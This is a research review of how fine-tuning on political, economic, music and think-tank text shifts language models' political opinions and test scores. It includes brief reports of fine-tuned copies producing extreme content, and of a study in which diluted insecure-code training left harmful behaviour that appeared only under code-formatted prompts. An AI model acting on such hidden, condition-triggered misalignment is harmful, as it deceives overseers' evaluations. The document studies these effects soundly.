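Other completions didn't consistently follow the direction of the push. The model generated arguments against repealing Obamacare whether Tam pushed it left or right. It generated an attack on adding seats to the Supreme Court, an idea associated with Democrats, when pushed left, and an argument that adding them would be constitutional when pushed right. Removing the partisan component didn't reliably make the model neutral either, since its output then described Medicare for All as "a step back for patient care". Tam describes patterns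 and examples but doesn't report how many of the 150 completions changed sides.

Other studies found similar structure in attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), altering a quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's heads moved its Political Compass answers in the intended direction across 11 prompt wordings. Kim, Evans and Schein's *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) examined the chat version of Llama-2-7B, the same model that Chen and colleagues trained. They asked the model to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians, then trained probes on its activations to predict the politicians' positions, as estimated from their votes. Predictions from the best single head had a rank correlation of 0.85 with those positions. Probes trained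 only on politicians also predicted the slant of news outlets, with a correlation of about 0.80. The model therefore had something like a common left-right scale for politicians and news outlets before it was fine-tuned on IdeoINST.

### A left-right variable or an imitated speaker?

One possible explanation of transfer is that the model has a general left-right variable. Training on right-leaning answers about immigration could shift that variable to the right, along with every answer that depends on it. This explanation fits GPT-3.5's results well, because the topic of the training answers made so little difference.

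A second explanation is that the model infers what type of person would give these answers, such as an American conservative, and then imitates that person on every issue. Terry describes an experiment that shows this kind of inference outside politics. Betley and colleagues trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds, and it began to behave more generally as if it lived in the nineteenth century.

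*Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) shows that a one-line prompt to imitate a speaker can change a model's political associations very broadly, without any training. The researchers prompted Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, then measured where 9,493 common words fell on two lines inside the model, one from liberal to conservative and the other from good to bad. With no prompt, the words' positions on the two lines were unrelated (a correlation of 0.02). As a liberal, the model placed liberal words towards "good" (0.75), and as a conservative it placed conservative words there (0.79).

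To find the partisan directions, Tam labelled each tweet by its author's party, and Kim and colleagues prompted models with politicians' names. Because both methods rely on who is speaking, the directions don't show which explanation is right. Some of Tam's results look more like imitation of a type of person than a change of policy position. Asked for the best places to move to, the model recommended cities such as Austin and Portland when pushed left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when pushed right.

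*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* provides some evidence against the speaker explanation. Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5 32B to name Southern teams as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states, expecting the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Instead, the two copies gave similar political answers, with no clear partisan lean. But training on fewer than 100 very short answers made both copies less coherent. For example, the coastal copy explained its support for abortion with the sentence "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". A favourite team is also a weak indicator of a person's politics.

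*Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj et al., 2024) tested how much a model can infer about a person from a single opinion. It used a survey in which 564 Americans had judged 64 controversial statements, grouped into nine clusters of beliefs that tend to go together. When the prompt contained only a respondent's demographic details, ChatGPT's predictions were off by an average of 1.70 points on a scale from -3 to +3. Adding one of the respondent's opinions reduced the error to 1.34 for other statements in the same cluster, but adding an opinion from a different cluster reduced it only to 1.67.

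The model evidently uses knowledge of which beliefs real people tend to hold together, as the speaker explanation requires. The largest improvement was for beliefs about ghosts and other supernatural topics, where a left-right variable would hardly help. For partisan issues, however, one opinion reduced the error only from 1.41 to 1.34, so these results are weaker evidence about transfer between political topics.

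Shared arguments could also produce some transfer without either mechanism, but they are unlikely to be the main cause. A model that has learned to defend border walls by appealing to security and the rule of law could reuse the same arguments to defend police officers in schools, yet right-leaning views did not transfer between these two topics in Llama-2-7B.

### Observations that would tell them apart

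The two explanations make different predictions about people who hold left-wing views on some issues and right-wing views on others. A Catholic writer, for example, might oppose abortion but support welfare and the admission of refugees. A researcher could train a model only on this writer's answers about abortion, leaving in the religious language that identifies the speaker, and then ask the model about refugees. Its answers should become less favorable to admitting refugees if training moves a general left-right variable, but more favorable if the model imitates the speaker.

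Another approach is to separate opinions from signs of who holds them. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) does this in prompts by combining left-leaning and right-leaning narratives with separate labels for the user's identity. The narratives contain no identity claims or religious, occupational or regional vocabulary. A researcher could build training sets the same way, some with opinions but no clues to the speaker and others with a conservative's biography but no opinions. If training on the biographies alone changed the model's answers on tax, that would be good evidence for imitation. Transfer from the opinions alone would be harder to interpret, because a model can also infer the kind of speaker from an opinion.

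Questions outside politics would also help show what the training changed. If a copy of the model trained on right-leaning immigration answers also began to recommend different cities or claim to have a family and a church, it would have learned more than a position on a political axis.

The two mechanisms may overlap. If most people who write about politics hold consistently left-wing or right-wing views, a model could use the same direction to represent both the position and the type of speaker. A single axis can also mix several political concepts, so Hu, Yang and colleagues examine several dimensions in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*.

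### Does fine-tuning act through the direction?

Neither Tam nor Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a model. A direction found before political training shows that the model has a representation training could use, but training might change the answers in another way. Most of the neurons Zhang and colleagues selected in Llama 3.1 8B are in its last layers, well after the layer where Tam intervened.

A direction's relation to other concepts can also change when the model adopts a different perspective. Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes for truth on uncontroversial statements, with no persona in the prompt. When they applied the probes to controversial claims, the readings slanted towards whichever political persona the model had adopted. Fine-tuning could make an existing probe misleading in the same way.

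To find out whether training uses Tam's direction, a researcher could fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on right-leaning immigration answers and have the original and the trained copy read the same questions about guns. If d is the difference between their lists of numbers at layer 18, the share of the change that lies along the partisan direction w is

share = (d · w)² / |d|²

A change in a random direction would have an average share of 1/4,096, or about 0.02 per cent, so even a share of 5 per cent would be far above chance. A large share would only show a correlation, so the researcher would also need to undo the change along w in the trained copy and ask the questions again. If its answers on guns returned to where they started, the transfer would depend on w. If they stayed to the right, fine-tuning would have moved them through some other change.

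## How economics answers and think-tank texts change unrelated opinions

Chen and colleagues trained models on openly political answers. Graham and colleagues asked whether dry professional text, with no parties or politicians in it, also shifts a model's opinions on subjects the text never mentions. In their main experiment, they trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 on right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to 200 economics questions.

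### Three answers to every question

Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, wrote all three answers to each question in a single response, so they differ mainly in stance. Its instructions listed economists such as Milton Friedman as examples to follow for the right-leaning answers, and Joseph Stiglitz and Thomas Piketty for the left-leaning ones. Claude had to write in dry academic prose and avoid parties, politicians, culture-war topics and moral language about fairness or freedom. GPT-4.1 received the questions and answers without these instructions.

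On the best tax base, the right-leaning answer warns against taxing capital, while the left-leaning answer favours it. The balanced answer starts from the Ramsey principle, under which governments tax the goods people keep buying when prices rise, then objects that many of these goods are necessities. All three answers would look unremarkable in a textbook, and every set passed OpenAI's moderation check.

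### Shifts on other subjects

The researchers then asked each copy open questions on subjects such as criminal justice, health and history before 1900. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left), so a negative shift means a move to the right. The average shift was -0.186 for the right-trained copy and +0.168 for the left-trained one. Another table, which averages ten subjects, lists both shifts as 0.20, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

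Three other judges scored the same answers. The table gives their averages over the ten subjects.

| Training answers | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | -0.20 | -0.14 | -0.21 | -0.20 |
| Left-leaning | +0.20 | +0.24 | +0.15 | +0.22 |
| Balanced | -0.05 | -0.03 | -0.02 | -0.05 |
| Right-leaning, conversational | -0.13 | -0.08 | -0.15 | -0.10 |
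| Left-leaning, conversational | +0.16 | +0.19 | +0.12 | +0.18 |

The judges agree on the direction of each shift but not on which side moved further, so these figures don't show whether a model is easier to push left or right.

The right-trained copy moved most on criminal justice (-0.32), further than on new economics questions (-0.26). GPT-4.1's answers on criminal justice started furthest to the left, at 0.65, so they had more room to move right. On everyday subjects such as food and work, the right-trained copy moved an average of 0.13 to the right and the left-trained copy 0.14 to the left. Answers to questions with no obvious political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly moved. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that, after training on liberal and conservative conversations, shifts were similarly smaller on topics further from the trained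 one.

The training also changed answers to questions about physical direction, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. GPT-4.1 originally chose right 45 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for the right-trained copy and 36 per cent for the left-trained copy. Preferences between east and west didn't change. The model apparently connects arguments about tax with the words "left" and "right" themselves, as well as with the political positions they name.

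### Why balanced answers moved the model right

The balanced copy moved to the right on all ten subjects. Graham and colleagues' figures suggest that it had learned to give even-handed answers, which score 0.5 on this scale. This is a simpler explanation than theirs, which is that balanced economics slants to the right. Before training, the model's average scores on the ten subjects ranged from 0.54 to 0.65. After balanced training, all ten were between 0.51 and 0.54, and the largest shifts were on the subjects where the model had started furthest left.

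The right-trained copy can't be explained this way. It ended between 0.32 and 0.41 on every subject, well past the midpoint.

### Academic and conversational wording

The conversational wording weakened the effect on judged free-text answers. But on tests with fixed answers, including the Political Compass, the right-leaning model trained on conversational text moved further than the one trained on academic text.

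One of these tests has 159 questions, each with a right-leaning and a left-leaning option. GPT-4.1 chose the left-leaning option 70 per cent of the time, the right-trained academic copy 42 per cent and the conversational copy 33 per cent. Perhaps a copy that writes like an assistant hedges in free-form answers, so a judge scores them as nearly neutral, but shows its preference when it must choose one of the two options.

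The first version of this test overstated the model's shift because it always listed the right-leaning option first. Training on right-leaning academic texts had made the model more likely to pick whichever option came first, so its measured shift was 38 percentage points instead of 27.

### Prompting with the same examples

Graham and colleagues put five training answers in the untrained model's prompt, presented them as its own earlier replies, and told it to keep the same values "across all topics". On economics questions, this had most of the effect of training. On the other ten subjects, the left-leaning answers produced about three quarters of the trained shift (+0.15 compared with +0.20), but the right-leaning answers produced almost none of it (-0.01 compared with -0.21). On criminal justice, the right-leaning answers moved the model left by 0.11.

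The paper recommends using this kind of prompt to predict which way training will move a model. The prediction is right for the left-leaning answers but wrong for the right-leaning ones. This may be partly because prompting with any opinionated examples makes GPT-4.1 lean further left. Examples of snobbish answers about classical music also had that effect, although training on such answers moved the model slightly right. Measuring the gap between the right and left versions removes any shift common to both. The gap was 0.16 for prompting and 0.40 for training, so five examples in a prompt had about two fifths of the effect of training.

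This comparison still favours training, because the trained copies learned from 200 examples while the prompts contained only five. All 200 answers total about 30,000 words, which would fit in a single GPT-4.1 prompt, but the researchers didn't try that.

Framing probably doesn't explain the weak result, because Graham and colleagues already presented their examples as demonstrations to continue. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested harmful answers instead of political ones in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* and found that they spread to unrelated questions much more with this framing. The difference was 30 to 32 percentage points in one Gemini model, though the effect varied between models.

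### Business questions, workplace advice and country music

Three further experiments used text that a company might train on, or that has no policy content. Training on answers to 62 practical finance questions, such as whether to issue bonds or borrow from a bank, shifted the model by -0.135 when the answers leaned right and +0.131 when they leaned left. Training on 50 pieces of workplace advice shifted it by +0.152. The workplace advice is more political than the paper's title suggests, since it explicitly takes progressive positions on pronouns, pay equity and compulsory office attendance.

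The music answers don't mention policy, yet their right-leaning version had one of the largest effects in the study. A hundred short answers preferring country music moved the model about 0.22 to the right across the ten subjects, slightly further than the economics answers. A hundred answers preferring hip-hop, indie and pop moved it about 0.15 to the left.

This contrasts with *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, in which fine-tuning a model on preferences for Southern or coastal teams shifted its political beliefs in no consistent direction. The models differ, but the sports answers were also only team names, whereas the music answers give reasons. One music answer recommends "Real songs with real instruments, and lyrics that aren't filthy" for children, which expresses traditional values even though its subject is music.

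The copy trained on snobbish classical-music answers moved left on the environment and right on personal relationships. Graham and colleagues suggest on their conference poster that the models adopt specific personas instead of becoming purely right-wing. This fits the imitated-speaker explanation of transfer better than an explanation based on a single left-right variable.

### Questions and answers published by think tanks

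A language model wrote all the training text described so far. To test whether human writing has the same effect, Graham and colleagues collected questions and answers from the websites of five American think tanks, mostly from FAQ pages, primers and glossaries. The right-leaning set has 147 examples from the Tax Foundation, the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute. The left-leaning set has 92 from the Economic Policy Institute and the Center for American Progress. The researchers kept the answers word for word and used fixed templates to turn glossary entries into questions.

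Two pages, which may or may not be in the sets, illustrate the style by presenting a political position as a summary of evidence. Tax Foundation's *Corporate Income Taxes* cites academic studies as evidence that higher corporate tax rates depress wages and reduce employment. The Economic Policy Institute's *Press Releases* page announces a guide that cites research as evidence that raising minimum wages increases incomes without meaningfully increasing unemployment.

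A think tank doesn't have to win elections, so it has less reason than a party to play down unpopular views. The texts' labels come from the organisations' known leanings. Cato and Heritage disagree about immigration, but this matters little because the right-leaning set covers tax and economic policy.

| Subject | Score before training | Shift, right-leaning set | Shift, left-leaning set |
|---|---|---|---|
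| Criminal justice | 0.65 | -0.08 | +0.10 |
| Non-Western politics | 0.55 | -0.05 | +0.17 |
| Environment and nature | 0.63 | -0.14 | +0.03 |
| Science and technology | 0.56 | -0.09 | +0.05 |
| Moral questions | 0.55 | -0.03 | +0.10 |
| History before 1900 | 0.59 | -0.09 | +0.11 |
| Health and medicine | 0.58 | -0.05 | +0.14 |
| Education | 0.59 | -0.02 | +0.12 |
| Personal relationships | 0.55 | -0.09 | +0.12 |
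| Cultural taste | 0.54 | -0.05 | +0.11 |
| Average of the ten | 0.58 | -0.07 | +0.11 |
| Average of eight everyday subjects | 0.51 | -0.02 | +0.03 |

Both copies moved in the expected direction on every political subject, while everyday preferences barely changed. The gap between the copies is 0.18, less than half the 0.40 that the economics answers produced. The think-tank sets are smaller, and a glossary entry has less of a stance than an answer written to represent one school of economics.

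The evidence for the right-leaning set is weaker than it looks, because the copy trained on it ended at an average of 0.51, close to the 0.53 of the copy trained on balanced economics. The tax explainers may have made the model more right-wing or just more even-handed. Training a copy on neutral explainers, such as those from a tax authority, would help to show which. Even-handedness can't explain the left-leaning copy's shift, since that copy moved away from the midpoint. But its training set covers guns, immigration and the minimum wage, so some of its movement on criminal justice comes from learning a subject it was trained on.

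Graham and colleagues trained one copy of the model on each set and conclude only that the effect doesn't require machine-written text. They report no Political Compass, Wahl-O-Mat or survey results for these two copies, the only ones trained on human-written political texts, so neither has reported results from a test designed by people.

### Answers to provocative questions

Some trained copies gave answers far more extreme than anything in their training sets. Right-trained copies defended claims about race and intelligence that GPT-4.1 normally dismisses, and left-trained copies argued that political violence can be necessary. Most of these answers came from two sets of 85 questions designed to provoke them. A judge scored the answers from 0 (no extreme content) to 1.

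| Training answers | Right-wing provocations | Left-wing provocations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Right-leaning, conversational | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Left-leaning, conversational | 0.08 | 0.29 |

Ideology can't fully explain these results, because the right-trained academic copy also became more extreme on left-wing questions, and the balanced copy became more extreme on both sets. An academic manner may lead a model to treat a hateful premise as a hypothesis worth discussing. The conversational copies are better evidence of a political effect, because they became much more extreme only on their own side's questions. A repeat of the right-wing test with more answers per question is also better evidence, because the right-trained academic copy scored 0.40 and the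 balanced one 0.29.

The copies of the model trained on think-tank texts also gave such answers. The share of responses scoring at least 0.7 rose from 0.4 per cent to 24.7 per cent after training on the right-leaning texts, and to 5.1 per cent after training on the left-leaning texts.

### German parties

Training on right-leaning economics answers moved the model's social score on the Political Compass from -8.10 to -6.62, a much smaller shift than on the economic axis. Training on left-leaning answers moved the social score to -9.49. The copy trained to prefer country music moved furthest, to +3.38 on the economic axis and +6.10 on the social axis, which put it in the right-authoritarian quadrant.

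The Wahl-O-Mat measures agreement with six parties instead of position on two axes. Graham and colleagues gave each copy the 2021 edition in German, although the copies' training text was in English. The table shows each copy's percentage agreement with each party.

| Training answers | Left | Greens | SPD | CDU/CSU | FDP | AfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.7 | 37.1 | 48.9 | 24.2 |
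| Right-leaning economics | 65.9 | 74.6 | 68.5 | 48.0 | 63.2 | 33.7 |
| Right-leaning, conversational | 44.4 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 62.0 | 76.6 | 49.7 |
| Balanced economics | 68.9 | 77.8 | 66.4 | 47.6 | 54.9 | 34.1 |
| Left-leaning economics | 92.7 | 90.1 | 70.5 | 27.1 | 40.2 | 17.9 |
| Left-leaning, conversational | 93.2 | 90.5 | 70.0 | 26.6 | 39.7 | 17.4 |
| Country music | 10.0 | 17.8 | 33.5 | 74.2 | 65.2 | 88.8 |
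| Hip-hop, indie and pop | 92.1 | 89.5 | 71.1 | 27.6 | 40.8 | 18.4 |

The shift carries over to a multi-party system, where agreement with each party shows differences that a single left-right score hides. The right-leaning copy agrees with the Christian democratic CDU/CSU and the far-right AfD almost as much as the balanced copy does. The two copies differ mainly on the free-market FDP, with which the right-leaning copy agrees 8 points more. Right-leaning economics therefore moved the model towards the party that shares those economic views, while the music answers moved it towards the AfD.

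Much of the remaining movement could come from less decisive answers. The researchers weighted each possible answer by the probability the model gave it, so a copy that gave "agree", "neutral" and "disagree" equal probability would agree about 50 per cent with most parties. Balanced training moved agreement with five of the six parties closer to 50 per cent. The questionnaire also covers economic policy, and the paper gives no results for individual statements, so it isn't clear how much of the FDP's gain reflects opinions on other subjects.

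### American survey answers

The changes look far smaller on OpinionsQA, a set of 1,506 Pew survey questions. This test compares the model's probabilities for the possible answers with the answers that a group of Americans gave:

representativeness = 1 − average distance between the two sets of answers

The distance measures how far probability would have to move along the answer scale to make the two answer distributions match, relative to the length of the scale. For example, if a question has four ordered options, the model puts all its probability on the first, and Democrats divide equally between the first and the second, then half the probability has to move one of three possible steps. The distance is 0.17 and the representativeness is 0.83.

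Graham and colleagues subtract the figure for Republicans from the figure for Democrats.

| Training answers | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.709 | 0.662 | +0.047 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.710 | 0.703 | +0.008 |
| Balanced economics | 0.724 | 0.690 | +0.034 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.701 | 0.628 | +0.072 |
| Country music | 0.619 | 0.677 | -0.058 |

A change from +0.05 to +0.01 or +0.07 isn't directly comparable with a shift of 0.20 on the judge's scale. Democrats and Republicans give overlapping answers to many survey questions, so even a perfect imitation of one party would produce only a modest difference. The average also combines topics with large changes and topics without them. On a 2020 survey about guns, the difference was +0.21 for the left-trained copy and -0.03 for the right-trained one. On trust in science, it was close to zero for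 both.

The separate columns show that after right-leaning training, the model matched Republicans better and Democrats no worse, which is what would happen if its answers became less one-sided. After left-leaning training, it moved away from Republicans without getting closer to Democrats. Only the country-music copy clearly moved away from one party's answers and toward the other's.

### A smaller model and diluted data

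The economics answers had much less effect on Gemma 3 12B. The right-leaning set shifted the model by an average of -0.04 and the left-leaning set by +0.09. The balanced set shifted it by -0.06, further right than the right-leaning set did, and again brought its scores on the ten main subjects to just above 0.5.

Gemma's opinions may be harder to shift with such training, but Gemma also received less training. Graham and colleagues trained it for about 100 steps (eight passes, with 16 examples per step), compared with 800 for GPT-4.1. The shifts grew when they doubled either the number of passes or the rank of the LoRA matrices, so longer training might have narrowed the difference between the two models.

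To test whether ordinary data dilutes the effect, they also mixed the 200 economics answers with 200 of GPT-4.1's own answers to everyday and programming questions. The left-leaning shift fell by half, to +0.10, but remained significant on all ten subjects. The right-leaning shift almost disappeared, falling to -0.02, and remained significant only on the environment and science. Graham and colleagues note that the right-leaning answers ran counter to GPT-4.1's existing leftward lean, and suggest that dilution weakens training more when it goes against a model's existing lean.

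Dilution was less effective in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Slanted answers made up only 2 per cent of the mixture and still changed Llama-2-7B's opinions, although there were 1,000 of them and they were explicitly political. Graham and colleagues took the idea of dilution from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which also found that mixing weakened but did not remove the effects of harmful training examples.

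Mixing in other training data can also hide an effect until a prompt resembles the texts that caused it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary answers and insecure computer code. With 20 per cent insecure code, the model gave harmful answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but 22.3 per cent of the time when the prompt asked for answers formatted as code. The diluted right-leaning copy might likewise lean right on criminal justice if asked in the language of an economics paper, but Graham and colleagues don't report such a test.

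### Newer models

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the study did not test any GPT-5 or GPT-6 model or any model that reasons before it answers. It used only supervised fine-tuning, so the effect of preference training on the same answers is also unknown.

Researchers outside OpenAI will soon be unable to repeat the main experiment. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, and its remaining active customers can start jobs only until 6 January 2027. On 14 January, it will shut down this version of GPT-4.1 and the models customers have fine-tuned from it. Follow-up studies will have to rely mainly on open models such as Gemma, where the effect has so far been much weaker.

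## Whether political content causes the change in test scores

Even fine-tuning on balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right in Graham and colleagues' experiment, so fine-tuning might change political scores whatever the text is about. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* by training four small open models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon3 7B and Gemma 3 4B) on political text and on non-political control text.

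### Eight datasets and 2,693 tests

The team chose four tasks and found a control text and a political text for each.

| Task | Control text | Political text |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Film reviews, labelled positive or negative | News articles, labelled left, right or centre |
| Conversation | General conversations | US voters' conversations with language models about politics |
| Question answering | Mathematics problems | Canadian political question-and-answer sessions |
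| Summarisation | Scientific papers | News stories about politics |

The team trained a separate copy of each model on each dataset with LoRA, which gave nine versions of every model, including the original. Each version took the Political Compass Test 80 times, with ten wordings of the instruction and eight combinations of the settings that control how a model picks its next word, for a total of 2,880 tests. The team discarded any test in which a model did not answer every statement, which left 2,693.

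An analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores among its possible sources, showed that both the wording and the fine-tuning affected the scores. The only exception was that fine-tuning didn't change Falcon's economic score on average. The other settings made little difference.

For each task, the team then used the Games-Howell test to compare the original model with the control-trained and politically trained copies. This test compares the averages of several groups in pairs without assuming that the scores in each group are equally spread out. The team counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. The table shows the share of the four tasks on which training significantly changed the score.

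| Model | Social, control text | Social, political text | Economic, control text | Economic, political text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Llama 3 | 100% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Falcon | 100% | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Mistral | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Control text changed Llama 3's social score in all four tasks, and political text changed it in three. A difference of one task is too small to show that control text has the larger effect. At a stricter threshold of 1 per cent, both kinds of text would have changed the score in three tasks (75 per cent). Two other entries don't match the paper's detailed results, which imply 100 per cent for Llama 3's economic score after control training and 50 per cent for Falcon's social score after political training. With or without these corrections, control text changed the scores about as often as political text did.

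The sizes of the shifts are more informative. These are the shifts for Llama 3, calculated from the differences between group averages. A positive number means a move towards the authoritarian end of the social scale or the right of the economic scale.

| Training text | Social shift | Economic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (control) | -1.39 | +0.45 |
| News articles | +0.20 | +2.43 |
| General conversations (control) | +0.77 | +2.17 |
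| Political conversations | -1.48 | +0.07 |
| Mathematics problems (control) | +0.72 | +3.20 |
| Canadian political questions | -1.57 | +0.40 |
| Scientific papers (control) | -0.94 | +0.53 |
| Political news stories | -0.47 | +0.96 |

All eight texts moved the economic score to the right, and mathematics moved it furthest. The control texts moved it by an average of 1.59 points and the political texts by 0.97. A researcher who had trained Llama 3 only on the news articles would have measured a shift of 2.43 points and might have attributed it to the articles' slant. A changed score alone doesn't show that a model has learned an ideology from its training text.

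Kamal and colleagues leave open why mathematics should have this effect. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning changes how readily the model agrees with statements. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, classified the test's 62 statements and found that agreement is the right-wing answer to 36 and the left-wing answer to 20. A model that agreed with everything would therefore score to the right of centre. But most of the imbalance is on the social axis, and the remaining statements divide almost evenly, 11 to 10, so agreement is unlikely to explain the economic shift. The economic score also depends on only 18 statements, according to *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), so a few changed answers can move it a long way.

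### Where the political content did matter

Kamal and colleagues conclude that scores change regardless of the content of the training text, but their figures don't fully support this. In all four tasks, Llama 3 ended with significantly different social scores after training on control text than after training on political text, even though the two kinds of text changed the score about equally often.

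The political datasets also weren't uniformly left-wing or right-wing. The news articles came from left, right and centre, and the model learned to label them, a task that doesn't require expressing their views. If a dataset contains opposing views, their effects can cancel out. The study therefore doesn't refute results from paired designs, in which left-leaning and right-leaning texts move two copies of a model in opposite directions.

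The voters' conversations come closest to having a consistent lean, because they tended to reduce the voters' support for the right. The copy of Llama 3 trained on them ended 2.10 points further left on economics and 2.25 points more libertarian than the copy trained on general conversations. The corresponding copies of Falcon and Mistral also ended more libertarian than their controls, by 1.04 and 2.63 points, but Gemma's ended 1.13 points more authoritarian. Ideology seems to have had some effect, though the two sets of conversations probably also differ in other ways, such as length and tone.

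The significance tests also have a weakness, because the team trained one copy per dataset and treated up to 80 tests of that copy as separate observations. Training the same model on the same text with a different random seed could produce a different score. The team trained three copies of each model on the scientific papers and judged them equivalent, but it compared the quality of their summaries, not their political scores. Even Falcon's summaries varied between seeds, scoring 0.20, 0.48 and 0.46 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference summary.

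### Separating the general effect from the ideological one

Suppose a model starts with an economic score of -4.0. A researcher trains one copy on right-leaning columns, one on left-leaning columns and one on gardening columns, with these invented results:

| Training text | Score afterwards | Shift | Shift beyond the control's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening (control) | -2.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Right-leaning | -0.5 | +3.5 | +2.0 |
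| Left-leaning | -4.5 | -0.5 | -2.0 |

The control copy's shift of +1.5 is the general effect of fine-tuning. Relative to the control copy, each political text moved the model 2.0 points in its own direction. If the researcher had trained only the right-leaning copy, the measured shift of 3.5 would have overstated the effect of ideology by 75 per cent. With only the left-leaning copy, the researcher might have concluded that left-leaning text has little effect.

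The paired copies give the average ideological effect even without a control:

ideological effect = (right shift − left shift) / 2 = (3.5 − (−0.5)) / 2 = 2.0

The general effect is in both shifts, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The 6.00-point gap between Graham and colleagues' two economics copies is therefore better evidence than either copy's shift. But a pair of copies isn't enough to tell how much each side's text contributed. If the gardening copy had also moved by +3.5, the right-leaning text would have added nothing, and the left-leaning text would account for the whole gap of 4.0.

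Something close to this happened with Gemma 3 12B. On the judge's 0-to-1 scale, it moved 0.039 to the right after training on Graham and colleagues' right-leaning economics answers and 0.087 to the left after training on the left-leaning ones. For another part of the study, the researchers trained a copy on 100 scientifically accurate answers about food safety, and it moved 0.032 to the right. Compared with that copy, the model trained on right-leaning answers was only 0.007 further right, while the one trained on left-leaning answers was 0.119 further left. The control is imperfect because the food safety set has half as many examples, but the comparison suggests that Gemma learned very little ideology from the right-leaning answers.

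The sports experiment in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* shows the opposite extreme, a large general effect and no clear ideological one. The copy trained to prefer Southern teams and the copy trained to prefer coastal teams both became more supportive of gun rights and abortion. Both also often rated their support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 0 out of 9, while the original model answered 5. One possible explanation in the paper is that training on short, definite preferences taught the models to express opinions, which the original normally declined to do.

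### Wording and forced choice

Small changes to a question can move a model's score by several points, even without any training. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed 12 studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test and found that ten of them forced the model to pick one of the four options. When the researchers offered the options without requiring a choice, none of the ten models they tested gave a valid answer to every statement. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave almost no valid answers, usually explaining that an AI has no personal opinions and often setting out both sides.

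Some models chose an answer only when the instructions pressed them strongly, for example by saying that the user would lose their job if the model didn't choose. Röttger and colleagues used this instruction with ten near-identical wordings of the question on the two most compliant models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. When asked how it "perceives" the statements, GPT-3.5 scored -1.5 on the economic axis and -1.9 on the social axis. When told to "state" its opinion, it scored -3.2 and -4.4. The gap between these two results is larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test website's 2020 chart. GPT-3.5 also gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements depending on the wording.

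GPT-3.5 and Mistral were then asked to write free text, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements when it had to choose an option but mostly disagreed with them when it wrote freely. Mistral did the same on 23 statements. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement. Similarly, the copies trained on European Parliament speeches often gave justifications that contradicted the options they chose.

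These models are old, but the problem remains. *Navigating the digital spectrum* tested eight open models in 14 languages and found that the wording, language and answer format could all change the scores. It concludes that one pass through a questionnaire "is not enough".

Using the same wording before and after training removes the wording's effect only if training doesn't change how the model responds to that wording. For Gemma and Mistral, Kamal and colleagues found significant interactions between training and wording on both axes, so the size of the shift depended on which of the ten instructions they used. An experiment with one wording could have reported an unusually large or small shift by chance.

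### Refusals and political lean

If a model refuses most political questions before training and answers them afterwards, its score can change even if its opinions don't. Suppose a scale counts left-wing answers as -1, right-wing answers as +1 and refusals as 0. A model that refuses 90 of 100 questions and gives six left-wing answers and four right-wing ones scores an average of -0.02. If it answers all 100 after training in the same proportion, with 60 left-wing answers and 40 right-wing ones, it scores -0.20.

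In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) measured refusals separately. They fine-tuned liberal and conservative copies of ChatGPT 3.5 and of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and asked each version how much it agreed with 105 statements. Another model classified each free-text answer as one of four levels of agreement or as a refusal to take a position.

| Model | Original | Liberal copy | Conservative copy |
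|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 92.55% refused | 0.42% | 1.66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.02% refused | 3.54% | 12.56% |

They analysed the results in two stages, with a method from educational testing called item response theory. The first stage estimates how likely a model is to refuse a given statement:

P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + exp[−α(θ − β)])

Here θ is the model's general tendency to refuse, β is the value of θ at which the model would refuse this statement half the time, and α is how sharply the statement separates models that refuse from models that answer. The second stage estimates political lean using only the answers that remain after refusals are removed. By this measure, both original models fell between their liberal and conservative copies. Wachter and colleagues conclude that ordinary chat models are less ideological than earlier studies suggested.

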